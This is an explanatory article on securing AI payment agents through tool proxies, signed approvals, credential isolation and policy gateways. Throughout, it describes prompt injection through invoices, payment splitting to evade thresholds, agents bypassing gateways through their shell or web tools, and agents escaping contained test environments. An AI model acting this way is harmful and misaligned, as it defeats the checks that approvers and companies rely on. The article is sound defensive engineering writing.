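# Trust Boundaries Between AI Decision Systems, Execution Infrastructure and Human Approvers

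## Who decides, who executes and who approves

An AI agent is a language model and surrounding software that pursue a goal by calling other programs. It can read email, query a database, change a file or order a bank transfer. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse, so security engineers separate the software that chooses an action from the software that carries it out. They place a trust boundary between the two, where the receiving side checks everything before accepting it.

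The decision system is the AI model and the software around it, which choose an action but should not be able to carry it out alone. The execution infrastructure carries out actions and holds the credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a bank account or a database). An approver is a person, or sometimes another model, who must agree before a given action runs.

Suppose a company's AI agent handles supplier payments. An invoice for 48,000 euros arrives by email, and the agent asks to pay it. Company policy allows payments up to 1,000 euros automatically, requires one approver for payments above that and up to 25,000 euros, and requires two for anything larger, including this invoice.

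### One invoice, two systems

The simplest design has no boundary, and the agent itself holds the bank credential. The model reads the email, picks out the supplier's name, account number and amount, and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function, here one that sends money, with given arguments. The agent's software attaches the credential and forwards the order to the bank, which checks that the credential is valid and pays. The two-approver rule exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions. The agent is supposed to write to two managers and wait, but if the model overlooks the rule, the bank still receives a valid order.

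Adding an approval screen does not fix this. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes the same gap in software development. The person who approved a change to a code base typically also held the credential that authorised it. Now the agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without the review. Similarly, the agent could already have everything it needs to pay the 48,000 euro invoice while two managers are still reviewing it.

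With all the safeguards in place, the same invoice takes a longer route:

1. The agent produces the same tool call but has no bank credential. The call goes to a tool proxy, a separate program through which every tool call must pass and which can refuse it.
2. The proxy writes the payment in a canonical form, one fixed way of expressing an action as bytes, and computes a short fingerprint of it, the digest.
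3. The policy service, which answers whether a proposed action is allowed, refused or needs approval, compares 48,000 with the thresholds and asks for two approvals.
4. Two managers each receive an approval card, a screen showing the payee, account number and amount. The card takes these from the stored payment and ignores the agent's description of it. A manager who agrees signs the digest, and the result is a signed approval.
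5. The policy service confirms that the approvals come from two different authorised people and issues a signed decision, a permit for this exact payment.
6. The executor, the component that enforces the answer and performs the action, verifies the permit and compares its digest with that of the payment it is about to send. If they match, it uses the bank credential and writes a receipt, a signed record of the decision and the payment.

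The executor fails closed, meaning it does not pay if a manager declines, a signature does not verify or the policy service does not respond. If the agent changes the account number after the managers have signed, the digest changes and the permit no longer matches it. The agent relies on the execution infrastructure to pay, but the infrastructure checks everything it receives from the agent and gives the agent no control over those checks.

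The decision system should be unable to carry out an unauthorised action, whatever its intentions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) assumes a fully hostile agent that chooses every tool call and every word of explanation, retries at will and replays anything it has seen. An engineer who designs for that agent does not need to find out whether the real one is honest, misled or mistaken.

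Preventing unauthorised actions stops only what the policy does not allow. An agent could split a 48,000-euro invoice into 48 payments of 1,000 euros, each small enough to pass automatically, unless the policy also applies to their total. Kodathala and colleagues include such splitting among their attacks and concede that approval cannot stop effects the policy already permits.

### Why the model's own refusal is not a boundary

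A well-trained model will usually refuse a payment that looks fraudulent, but this is not a reliable safeguard, because the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoice all reach the model in one stream. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, where programmers fix the control logic in code and keep it apart from untrusted data. An agent decides what to do as it runs, using text that mixes instructions with untrusted data. An invoice may properly supply facts, such as an amount and a due date, but it has no authority over who gets paid. Training makes the model more likely to respect this limit, but nothing in the model enforces it.

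Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in material the agent will read. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a document, email or website. *A2AS* (2025) describes an attack almost identical to the supplier-payment case, in which hidden text in a legitimate-looking invoice makes a financial assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

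Filters that look for commands hidden in documents catch crude attacks. The test bill in *AutoDojo* (2026) contained nothing that read as a command, only payment details and a notice that the payment destination had changed. The filter let it through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. A supplier that really had changed banks might send the same notice, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is genuine, and somebody has to check with the supplier.

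*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides one large public measurement of how often such attacks succeed, based on a competition with prize money. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

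These conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and make no claim about how often attacks happen in the real world.

The models also date from late 2025, and some newer ones do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker allowed fifteen attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic measured no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser.

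This is real progress, but a low attack success rate is not a boundary, because an attacker decides how often to try and can easily send another invoice. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts and did not level off. At a rate of 0.5%, about one in every 200 attempts succeeds.

A model can also make mistakes when there is no attacker. A German supplier may write forty-eight thousand as "48.000", which an English reader could take for forty-eight, well under the automatic threshold. A payment reminder can look like a second invoice. The model's ability to refuse requests does not prevent these errors, because the requests look legitimate.

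*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested what an independent check adds by replaying 4,371 attacks against 14 current models in a simulated bank. People had written the attacks during a public contest to rob a payment agent. In one condition, the bank executed every transfer the model requested. In the other, the check first applied a fixed set of rules to each request. At the levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let 25,370 payments through. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the difference came from the check.

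These results call for some caution because Uchibeke works at APort Technologies and helped develop the specification under test, and because half of the forbidden transfers came from two of 790 contest sessions. The study also did not judge whether permitted recipients were owed the money they received. Still, the comparison isolates the right variable, and it measures money moved, whereas most earlier work measured whether a model could be fooled.

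### The older ideas behind the design

None of this began with AI. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to reckon with a hostile user who had every right to be logged in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the concept of a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. Anderson attached three requirements:

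- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can obtain any answer.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for calling the system secure.

Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these requirements. The system suspended its memory checks for most of the work it did on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine. A large language model fails the size requirement by a much wider margin, because it has billions of numerical parameters that nobody can inspect one by one. This is a good reason to build the policy service from ordinary rules rather than a second model.

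Saltzer and Schroeder turned such thinking into general design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of these, complete mediation, requires a system to check the authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under this principle, designers should also be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority changes. For example, a manager who could approve payments last month may have left the company. The principle is harder to apply to agents because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, one action by an agent can trigger effects in several tools, other agents and outside services, and a check at the first of these does not cover the rest.

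Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people can keep the keys, so one accident or one deceived employee is not enough to open the lock.

Accountants had long practised something similar when David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987, in a paper comparing commercial and military security policies. They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error. Their remedy was separation of duty, which divides an operation into parts and gives each part to a different person. In their example, one employee authorises a purchase order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and another authorises payment, so an invented purchase gets through only if they conspire. Requiring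 two managers for the 48,000 euro payment, an instance of the two-person rule, follows the same reasoning and likewise gives no protection if both managers collude.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

The components in the invoice example must verify that the messages they pass to one another are genuine and unaltered, and they use three cryptographic tools to do so.

A hash function turns data of any length into a digest of fixed length. Kodathala and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256-bit digests. The same input always gives the same digest, while changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a system can compare digests instead of whole documents. The function processes bytes without regard to their meaning, so "48000" and "48,000.00"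 produce different digests. The proxy therefore puts the payment into canonical form before hashing it. Hashing uses no secret, so an attacker who alters a payment can also compute a new digest. The original digest protects the payment only if the attacker cannot replace it.

A shared-key authentication code adds the secret, a key *k* that both the policy service and the executor hold. For a message *m*, the policy service computes a tag, *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*), and sends *m* and *t* together. HMAC is a common method of combining a key with a hash function. The executor computes the tag again with its own copy of *k* and compares the results. Nobody can produce a matching tag without the key, but checking a tag requires the same key, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the company later disputes the 48,000 euro payment, an auditor cannot tell from the tag whether the policy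 service issued the permit or the executor forged it. Kodathala acknowledged this shortcoming in the receipts of an earlier gateway, which relied on HMAC.

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check signatures. To approve the payment with digest *h*, a manager's phone computes *s* = Sign(private key, *h*). The executor, an auditor or the bank can then run Verify(public key, *h*, *s*), which returns yes or no. None of them can create a signature in the manager's name, because the public key can only verify. A copied signature still verifies, so the signed message needs an expiry time and a number valid for one use. The verifier must also have the right public key, because an attacker who can add a key to the list of approvers can approve payments.

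A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key on particular data, but not that the decision behind it was sound. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) demonstrated this on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent prepares a payment order for signature. Instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked products before anything was signed. Such manipulation can lead to a validly signed order for something the user did not intend. If the agent in the invoice example could sign its own payment orders, a misled agent would send the bank the attacker's account number with a valid signature.

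## Keeping credentials and control out of the AI's reach

In the safeguarded version of the invoice example, trust is one-way. The agent relies on the execution infrastructure, but the infrastructure checks everything the agent sends before accepting it and gives the agent no control over the checks. The agent accepts the executor's report that the bank has paid, but if the agent reports that two managers have approved, the executor ignores the claim and looks for their signatures.

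The term comes from directory services, the systems in which a company keeps its list of users and computers. There, one domain (a group of accounts and machines under common administration) can trust another without being trusted in return. Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory* explains that, between whole groups of domains, members of the trusted side can use resources on the trusting side, but not the other way round. For agents, this means the infrastructure may start, stop and inspect the agent's environment, while the agent has no such access to the infrastructure. The agent still has to ask for payments, so it needs a way to send requests across the boundary that grants it no authority.

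### What crosses the boundary

A proposed payment crosses as data, and the infrastructure treats each value in it as a claim to check. A result comes back, such as a payment reference, a refusal or a notice that approvals are pending. The agent's access to everything else is narrower:

| | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed payment | Yes | Yes, as a request without authority |
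| Result or refusal | Yes | No |
| Bank credential | No | No |
| Policy text | Designs differ | No |
| Approvals | Only the outcome | No |
| Execution log | Designs differ | No |

An agent that could edit the policy could raise the automatic limit from 1,000 to 50,000 euros and then make a valid request. If it could write to the approval channel, it could forge the managers' approval, and if it could write to the log, it could remove the evidence.

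Designers disagree about whether the agent should see the policy. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) hides it, although the gateway reveals a little of the policy each time it explains a refusal. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes letting the agent plan with the policy in view as useful, as long as the agent's interpretation of the rules is not binding. An agent that knows the thresholds makes fewer requests that are bound to be refused, but it also knows which amounts would stay under them.

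### Building the separation

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent can both use and reveal a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it. A misled payments agent could send money to the wrong account. It could also copy the bank token into an email, and an attacker could then use the token without the agent. Engineers can separate the agent from the token in four ways.

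The simplest way to keep credentials from an agent is to hold them in a separate process, along with the code that checks requests. Operating systems give each process its own memory, so the credentials are no longer in the agent's memory. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a fleet of healthcare agents in which a companion container beside each agent holds all the keys. The agent sends the companion a request without a key, and the companion adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests within the companion's limits on rate, size and destination, but doesn't get the keys. An audit of the same fleet had found keys in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user could read and in the agents' working folders.

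A separate process helps little if the agent can read that process's files or break out of its container and take over the host operating system. NVIDIA says that within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries, in some cases by finding an unexpected route from a laboratory environment to the open internet. Those agents were running with reduced model safeguards.

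If the checks run on a separate host, an attacker who controls the agent's whole machine still has to get past them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) achieves much the same effect on one physical computer by running the agent in one virtual machine and keeping the supervisor, the credentials and the log in another. Processor features isolate the two virtual machines from each other and from the computer's main operating system. The agent's virtual machine has no network or storage device that it can use independently, so every connection and file request goes through the supervisor. The agent receives fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations. These protections should hold even if an attacker controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the agent's virtual machine.

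This separation makes the system slower. On a prototype, the channel between the two virtual machines carried 51 to 70% less data per second than a channel within one machine. Abdollahi and colleagues report that file performance and the latency of short network messages worsened by less than 15%. They had to use a development board that imitates the processor features in software, because no commercial chip offered them at the time, and they call the results a best-effort approximation. The slowdown would hardly affect a payments agent, which exchanges only a few short messages per invoice.

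A separate host gives little protection if the agent's cloud account can reconfigure it. Anyone with that account could load a different policy, open the credential store as an administrator or switch off logging without breaking into anything. The execution side therefore needs its own administrative account, for which the agent has no credentials. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) treats an agent that can rewrite its policy files or unload its guards as one that has already escaped control. Kodathala distinguishes between users (who request actions), the agent's runtime (which passes on the requests) and administrators (who set policy). The token that identifies the runtime is never used to identify a user.

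Anyone who copies a permanent bank credential can use it until somebody revokes it, so it is safer to create a short-lived one only when the executor needs it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a broker that issues a credential at the moment of execution and limits it to the approved action, the target resource and a fixed period. For the 48,000 euro invoice, this could be a credential for one payment to one account, valid for a minute after the second manager signs. The bank would have to support such narrow credentials, and many outside services do not.

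When a service accepts only a broad credential, a vault can at least hide it from the agent. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a connection, and the vault attaches the credential to requests for that connection's registered address. All 16 checks gave the expected result. For example, the code could not find the credential in its environment or in the file locations tested, and three websites that echo whatever they receive did not return it. The vendor chose the checks, which are only a functional test, and Kenney and colleagues claim no more than that.

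In their own threat ratings, which are expert judgements on a scale up to 25, a vault lowers the rating for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. It lowers the rating for a connection with more rights than the task requires only from 20 to 15, because the token still permits everything it did before.

### Three designs from 2026

Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, a hosted service from April 2026, put the model loop, the session record, the credentials and the sandbox in which its model, Claude, runs code in one container. Anthropic later separated them. *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's account of the design, explains that a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the credential tokens. An attacker with those tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

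Anthropic moved the harness, the software that calls the model and routes its tool calls, out of the container. It now reaches the sandbox through a single function that takes a name and an input and returns a string. Credentials for outside tools stay in a vault. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential. For code repositories, the setup process instead uses the repository's access token to copy the code and configure the connection. Claude can then upload changes without handling the token, though a misled Claude could still upload bad code.

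Anthropic reports measurements of speed but gives no figures on attacks. The median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the wait in the slowest cases by over 90%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that customers can run the sandbox on their own infrastructure, so that the agent's code and files stay there, while Anthropic continues to run the model loop.

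The Agent Access Model, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, makes the individual task the unit of permission. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, presents it as a reference architecture and reports no measurements. When a task starts, the system works out the most it may ever do:

ceiling = task template ∩ initiator's authority ∩ agent service's authority

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets, and the data owners' rules can narrow the result further. The task's credential expires no later than the task does. It also works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so a stolen credential is useless on its own. The standard Silverlock suggests for this covers the type of request and its address but not its contents, so it would not reveal a changed payee or amount. The harness must therefore freeze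 the whole request before asking for authorisation and send exactly that version.

An agent's permissions can only shrink during a task. Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night, posts a summary for the finance team, and is also allowed to open support cases with a vendor. When the sensitive report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until all enforcement points confirm that the routes to the processor and the support desk are closed. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness and the network both block the attempt. The summary cannot leak the data either, because it has fixed fields and no free text. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised approved destination, an output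 format that allows too much, or a route outside the controls.

These designs differ in how far they trust the harness. Silverlock relies on it to enforce policy and hold the second key, with network rules as another barrier. Anthropic keeps credentials away from it. NVIDIA considers it a poor place for a security guarantee, because developers increasingly build harnesses for others to modify. If an attacker can run code inside Silverlock's harness, the main remaining protections are the network rules and the credential's short life. A company that lets its developers extend the harness freely would do better to treat it as part of the decision system.

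Kodathala's aiAuthZ, from July 2026, addresses a different problem, which is how to establish who is making a request. The user's software attaches a shared-key authentication code to every message, computed from the user and session identifiers, a hash of the text, a single-use number and a timestamp. By default, the gateway rejects messages with a timestamp outside a 300-second window. A valid message makes its sender the session's active user, and every later tool call must cite that message. If someone sends an email claiming to be the finance director, the gateway ignores the claim. The gateway runs on a separate machine, and its broker can insert secrets into a call after authorising it.

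Kodathala, working alone, tested this design by putting 15 models through eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. Apart from one model with incomplete data, the models refused between 38% and 100% of the scenarios, and the most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, but Kodathala acknowledges that the test guaranteed this result because the policy denied the caller those tools outright. Each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

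A more informative comparison used nine scenarios drawn from a published record of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that examined only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that its owner was entitled to use, so only the sender's identity could distinguish the attack from normal work. Kodathala built the simpler version for the comparison, so the result shows what identity checks add but doesn't test competing products.

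### How the separation fails

A company can undo all these protections by running the agent under an employee's account. The agent then inherits all of that employee's permissions and keeps them between tasks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses the established term "ambient authority" for such inherited power. The paper examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. In many systems, an installed skill gets all the permissions of the program that runs it, although nobody has granted it any particular credential.

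Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 as the confused deputy, a program that acts for two masters and cannot keep the authority it has from one separate from the authority it has from the other. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies this to agents, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever document it last retrieved. If a finance manager's agent runs under the manager's login, instructions in an invoice could lead it to approve that invoice, and the payment system would record the approval as the manager's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a resource and carries the permission to use it. The agent would receive a capability to read the invoice but none to approve it.

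Inherited authority is riskier when many people share an agent. NVIDIA evaluated agents, most of them connected to company chat systems, and found several that held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorised user on the internal network. Its testers could often extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. Inherited permissions also came into question after an outage at Amazon Web Services involving the coding agent Kiro (see also the two-person rule).

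Even a well-designed shared agent has trouble keeping information it has already read from users who may not see it. Silverlock describes an agent shared by Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the agent has used Alice's access to summarise a discussion, it is unclear what it may tell Bob. Checking Bob's identity establishes which actions he may request, but not which of Alice's facts are already in the model's context. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end, and cites *CI-Work*, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

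Many agent programs ask the user to confirm a risky command, but the code that displays the question and acts on the answer runs in the agent's own process, so an attacker who controls that process can skip the question. Adding an external gateway does not help if the agent has another way to act. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on beside the gateway, and the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. A payments agent with a web browser and a saved bank login could bypass a gateway in the same way.

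Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports overlapping tools. A stronger one is to place the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all secrets at the gateway, because a tool that bypasses the checks then has no credential to use.

Results returned to the agent are another weak point. A bank statement includes payment references written by other people, and an attacker may have put an instruction in one of them. The infrastructure can confirm that the bank returned this text, but not that the text is true. If the agent treats everything from the trusted side as equally reliable, it will trust the attacker's text as much as the bank's own data. Results can also contain secrets. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that some services repeat request headers in their replies, which could reveal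 to the agent the credential that the supervisor had kept from it.

Designers can reduce both risks by having the executor return less. To confirm the 48,000 euro payment, it only needs to return a status, an amount and an identifier that it generated itself. Returning less is much harder when the agent's job is to read invoices and correspondence, because it needs the free text.

### What a misled model can still do

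One-way trust applies only after the model has chosen an action, so a false notice of new bank details can mislead the agent as easily as before. The agent will then propose the wrong account, and it may defend the proposal convincingly. The boundary limits the damage to whatever the policy and the approvers let through, so a false invoice for 900 euros would still be paid automatically.

Checking the sender's identity does not close this gap. If a clerk asks the agent to process the day's invoices, the clerk's message is genuine, but an instruction hidden in one of the invoices takes effect under the clerk's authority. Kodathala tested two models on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, using 20 combinations of task and attack for each model. No attack succeeded even without a defence, but the models attempted seven calls that served the attacker. The gateway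 blocked all seven using a list of known payees, and the identity check contributed nothing.

The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed fell from 100% to 80%. A company that adopts such a rule for its suppliers needs a separate way, outside the agent's control, to add new ones.

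## The tool proxy that every action must pass through

A list of known payees protects a company only if every payment request goes through the program that checks requests against the list. In the invoice example, that program is the tool proxy.

### The payment's path

After reading the 48,000 euro invoice, the agent calls a function named `pay_supplier`. The proxy first identifies the caller by a token or certificate that the agent's runtime presents. It ignores any name in the arguments, because the model writes those. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes giving each agent a signed record of what it may do, called the Open Agent Passport. A sample passport permits charges of up to 5,000 dollars each and 25,000 dollars a day. If the agent's passport is suspended or does not list payments, the proxy refuses the call before checking the amount.

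The proxy then checks the arguments against a closed schema, which lists the arguments a function takes and the type of each, and rejects any others. A supplier payment, for example, needs a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount in whole cents and a currency. If the model adds a field such as "approved: yes", the proxy refuses the call. An amount written as "48.000" could mean 48 or 48,000, but in whole cents it is either 4800 or 4800000. Later components therefore don't have to interpret the amount, although the model may already have converted it incorrectly.

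A company can also leave the account number out of the schema and have the proxy look it up in the supplier register, which the agent cannot edit. An invoice with a false notice of new bank details then cannot redirect the payment unless someone believes the notice and changes the register.

Next, the proxy sends the caller's identity and the checked arguments to the policy service, which requires two approvals for a payment of 48,000 euros. The proxy holds the payment until they arrive. Some products leave customers to build the approval step themselves. For example, Uchibeke's specification includes a verdict that refers an action to a person, but in March 2026 the reference software did not yet handle it.

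Once the managers have agreed and the executor has verified the signed permit (see Signed decisions), the executor attaches the bank credential and sends the order. The bank's reply passes through a filter that removes everything the agent does not need. The Agent Control Specification, an open format that Microsoft publishes for such checks, has a separate checkpoint for this after a tool runs and before its output reaches the model.

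The proxy also needs to reply when it refuses an action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system that, by default, returns an error message with the reason and asks the agent to continue the user's task by other means. In one test, attackers had misled a medical-records agent into calling a function that deletes a database. After the system refused the call, the agent rewrote its code and completed the user's task.

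### A rule for supplier payments

The company's policy for this function fits in a few lines:

```
pay_supplier(supplier, invoice, amount, currency)
    refuse             if supplier is not in the register
    refuse             if currency is not EUR
    allow              if amount is at most 1,000
    ask 1 approver     if amount is at most 25,000
    ask 2 approvers    if amount is above 25,000
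any other request: refuse
```

The policy service checks the policy from the top and stops at the first line that applies. For an invoice of 48,000 euros from a registered supplier, that line requires two approvers. The rule applies to each payment separately, so it does not catch split invoices (see What approvers catch and how many requests they can handle).

The last line of the policy covers cases its writers did not foresee. If a developer gives the agent a new refund tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool until somebody adds one. Progent works the same way. It checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, whatever order they were written in, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

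Designers have to choose how much a rule can express. Uchibeke's rules can only compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list. They contain no loops, so every check finishes. A policy for one kind of action usually has three to eight rules. Such rules cannot express some reasonable policies, such as Uchibeke's example of allowing a transfer only if the caller's manager has approved it, the account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below a 30-day average.

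A rule also has to cover the case where the check itself fails. If the policy service does not respond while the invoice is waiting, a proxy that fails closed refuses the payment, and the supplier may get its money late. Failing open lets the payment through, which gives an attacker a reason to overload the policy service. Uchibeke's specification requires a refusal when the passport has expired, the policy is missing or the request is incomplete. In a public test of the system, 173 of 2,419 refusals came from requests with missing fields or values of the wrong type.

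If the proxy fails closed, an outage of the policy service also stops payments, and people under pressure will want to switch the check off. Uchibeke's system lets operators choose to fail open during development or migration, and it logs that choice. A company is better off with a manual procedure for urgent payments that keeps the same approval thresholds, because a temporary exemption can easily become permanent.

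### Where to put the check

Engineers can put the check inside the agent program, on the network between the agent and the outside world, or at the resource that carries out the action.

| Placement | What it can examine | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook inside the agent program | Tool name, arguments and the history of the session | Code running in the same process, a program the agent starts, or a tool the hook does not cover |
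| Network gateway | Destination, headers and contents of each request | A direct connection, another protocol, or an action on the agent's own machine |
| Check at the resource | The final request and the credential behind it | A different credential with wider rights, or administrative access to the resource |

A hook is a piece of code that the agent program runs before every tool call. It is easy to add, because many agent programs already provide a place for one, and it can use everything the program has recorded about the session. Uchibeke's specification uses hooks in coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. It assumes that those programs always call the hook, so an attacker who controls the program can skip it. An agent with a command line can also start a script that contacts the bank, and the hook receives only the command that started the script.

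Microsoft's Agent Control Specification standardises this placement. A company writes one file listing the points where the agent program must consult the policy. It can choose from eight: when the agent starts and stops, when it receives a user's input or gives its final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. The policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. With this standard, a security team does not have to rewrite its rules for every agent framework. But the agent program both enforces the verdict and supplies the facts the policy uses to decide, such as earlier tool calls and the state of approvals. If the program reports that two managers have approved, the policy has no independent evidence that they did.

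A network gateway runs outside the agent program. *CrabTrap* describes one that the financial technology company Brex built for its own agents and released as open source. An operator sets two standard environment variables to send the agent's web requests through the gateway. The gateway presents its own certificate to the agent so that it can read encrypted traffic, and it works with any programming language or framework. However, it intercepts only web requests, so it cannot detect changes the agent makes to files on its own machine.

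A check at the resource is the hardest to avoid, because nothing the agent does to its own environment affects it. A bank that sets a limit on a credential will enforce it however the request arrives. But the bank does not know whether the company has already paid the invoice or who should approve it, and each outside service defines limits differently. The company can solve part of this by running its own payment service, which performs the check and is the only holder of the bank credential.

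Combining two placements does not guarantee that one covers the gaps in the other. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. Some of the files it read contained an instruction to send a secret to the same service. With a sandbox that blocked the network, no attack did harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. Singh and Srinivasa then added a mediator outside the sandbox that delivered requests to approved addresses. The legitimate uploads worked again, but the agent could also send the secret, because the mediator checked only the address.

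In the next test, the mediator refused any upload containing a complete line from the secret file. All the legitimate work still went through, but two attacks succeeded by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a further small test, a rule that fixed the exact text the agent could publish stopped the leak. At first this rule also rejected legitimate uploads with slightly different formatting, until the check was changed to put text into a standard form before comparing it. These experiments used one model and few tasks, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. But the flaw they demonstrate could also exist in a payments proxy, which might approve a request because it is going to the company's bank without checking who gets the money.

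### Removing every other route

A proxy is mandatory only if the agent has no other way to act. Kodathala's agents, described in the previous section, bypassed a gateway by using the web and shell tools they already had. Programs can ignore CrabTrap's variables, so Brex also offers firewall rules that block any connection not addressed to the gateway. Brex describes these rules as an extra layer, but without them or an equivalent, the agent's use of the gateway is voluntary.

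The bank's programming interface and website are the obvious ways for the payments agent to make a payment, but there may be others. If the accounting system sends a payment file to the bank every evening, anyone who can add a line to that file can make a payment. The agent might also email someone in the finance team who pays invoices on request.

The company should remove both the routes and the credentials, since either can reappear. A password may turn up in an old email, or a developer may open a network connection for an unrelated tool. If the company removes only one, a single accident that restores it is enough to give the agent a way around the proxy.

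In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Google describes the safe proxies it uses to review, approve and run risky commands on the systems behind its products. The proxies are meant to limit the damage that privileged administrators can do, by accident or on purpose. According to Google's account of how it protects production services, they offer a predefined set of commands, so an administrator picks from a list instead of typing arbitrary commands.

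For agents, the important control is in the target systems behind the proxy. Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* (2023) quotes Google's explanation that it configures these systems to accept calls only from the proxy, with a list of which roles may run which commands. An administrator who finds another network path to a target system still cannot make calls through it. Google therefore does not have to find and close every path, which would be difficult in a large company. A payments team can do the same by having its payment service reject any request that does not come from the proxy.

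Financial regulation offers a precedent for who should run the check. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them, often with automated programs. The broker must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. The broker cannot rely on a trading firm's own software checks as a substitute, even if they are excellent. Similarly, an agent's own checks are useful, but the proxy should run the checks that decide whether an action goes ahead.

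In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents that had reached outside systems from test environments meant to be contained. These cases show that a nearly complete boundary can still fail badly. An agent that tries many approaches to a task needs only one uncovered route, and once it finds that route, the checks on the others do not slow it down. A company should therefore have someone test the boundary from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's own accounts, and repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool.

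### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same request every time, and people can read and test it in advance. But it can only compare values its author has named. The payment rule above handles amounts and suppliers well, but no fixed rule can check whether an email to a supplier gives away a confidential price.

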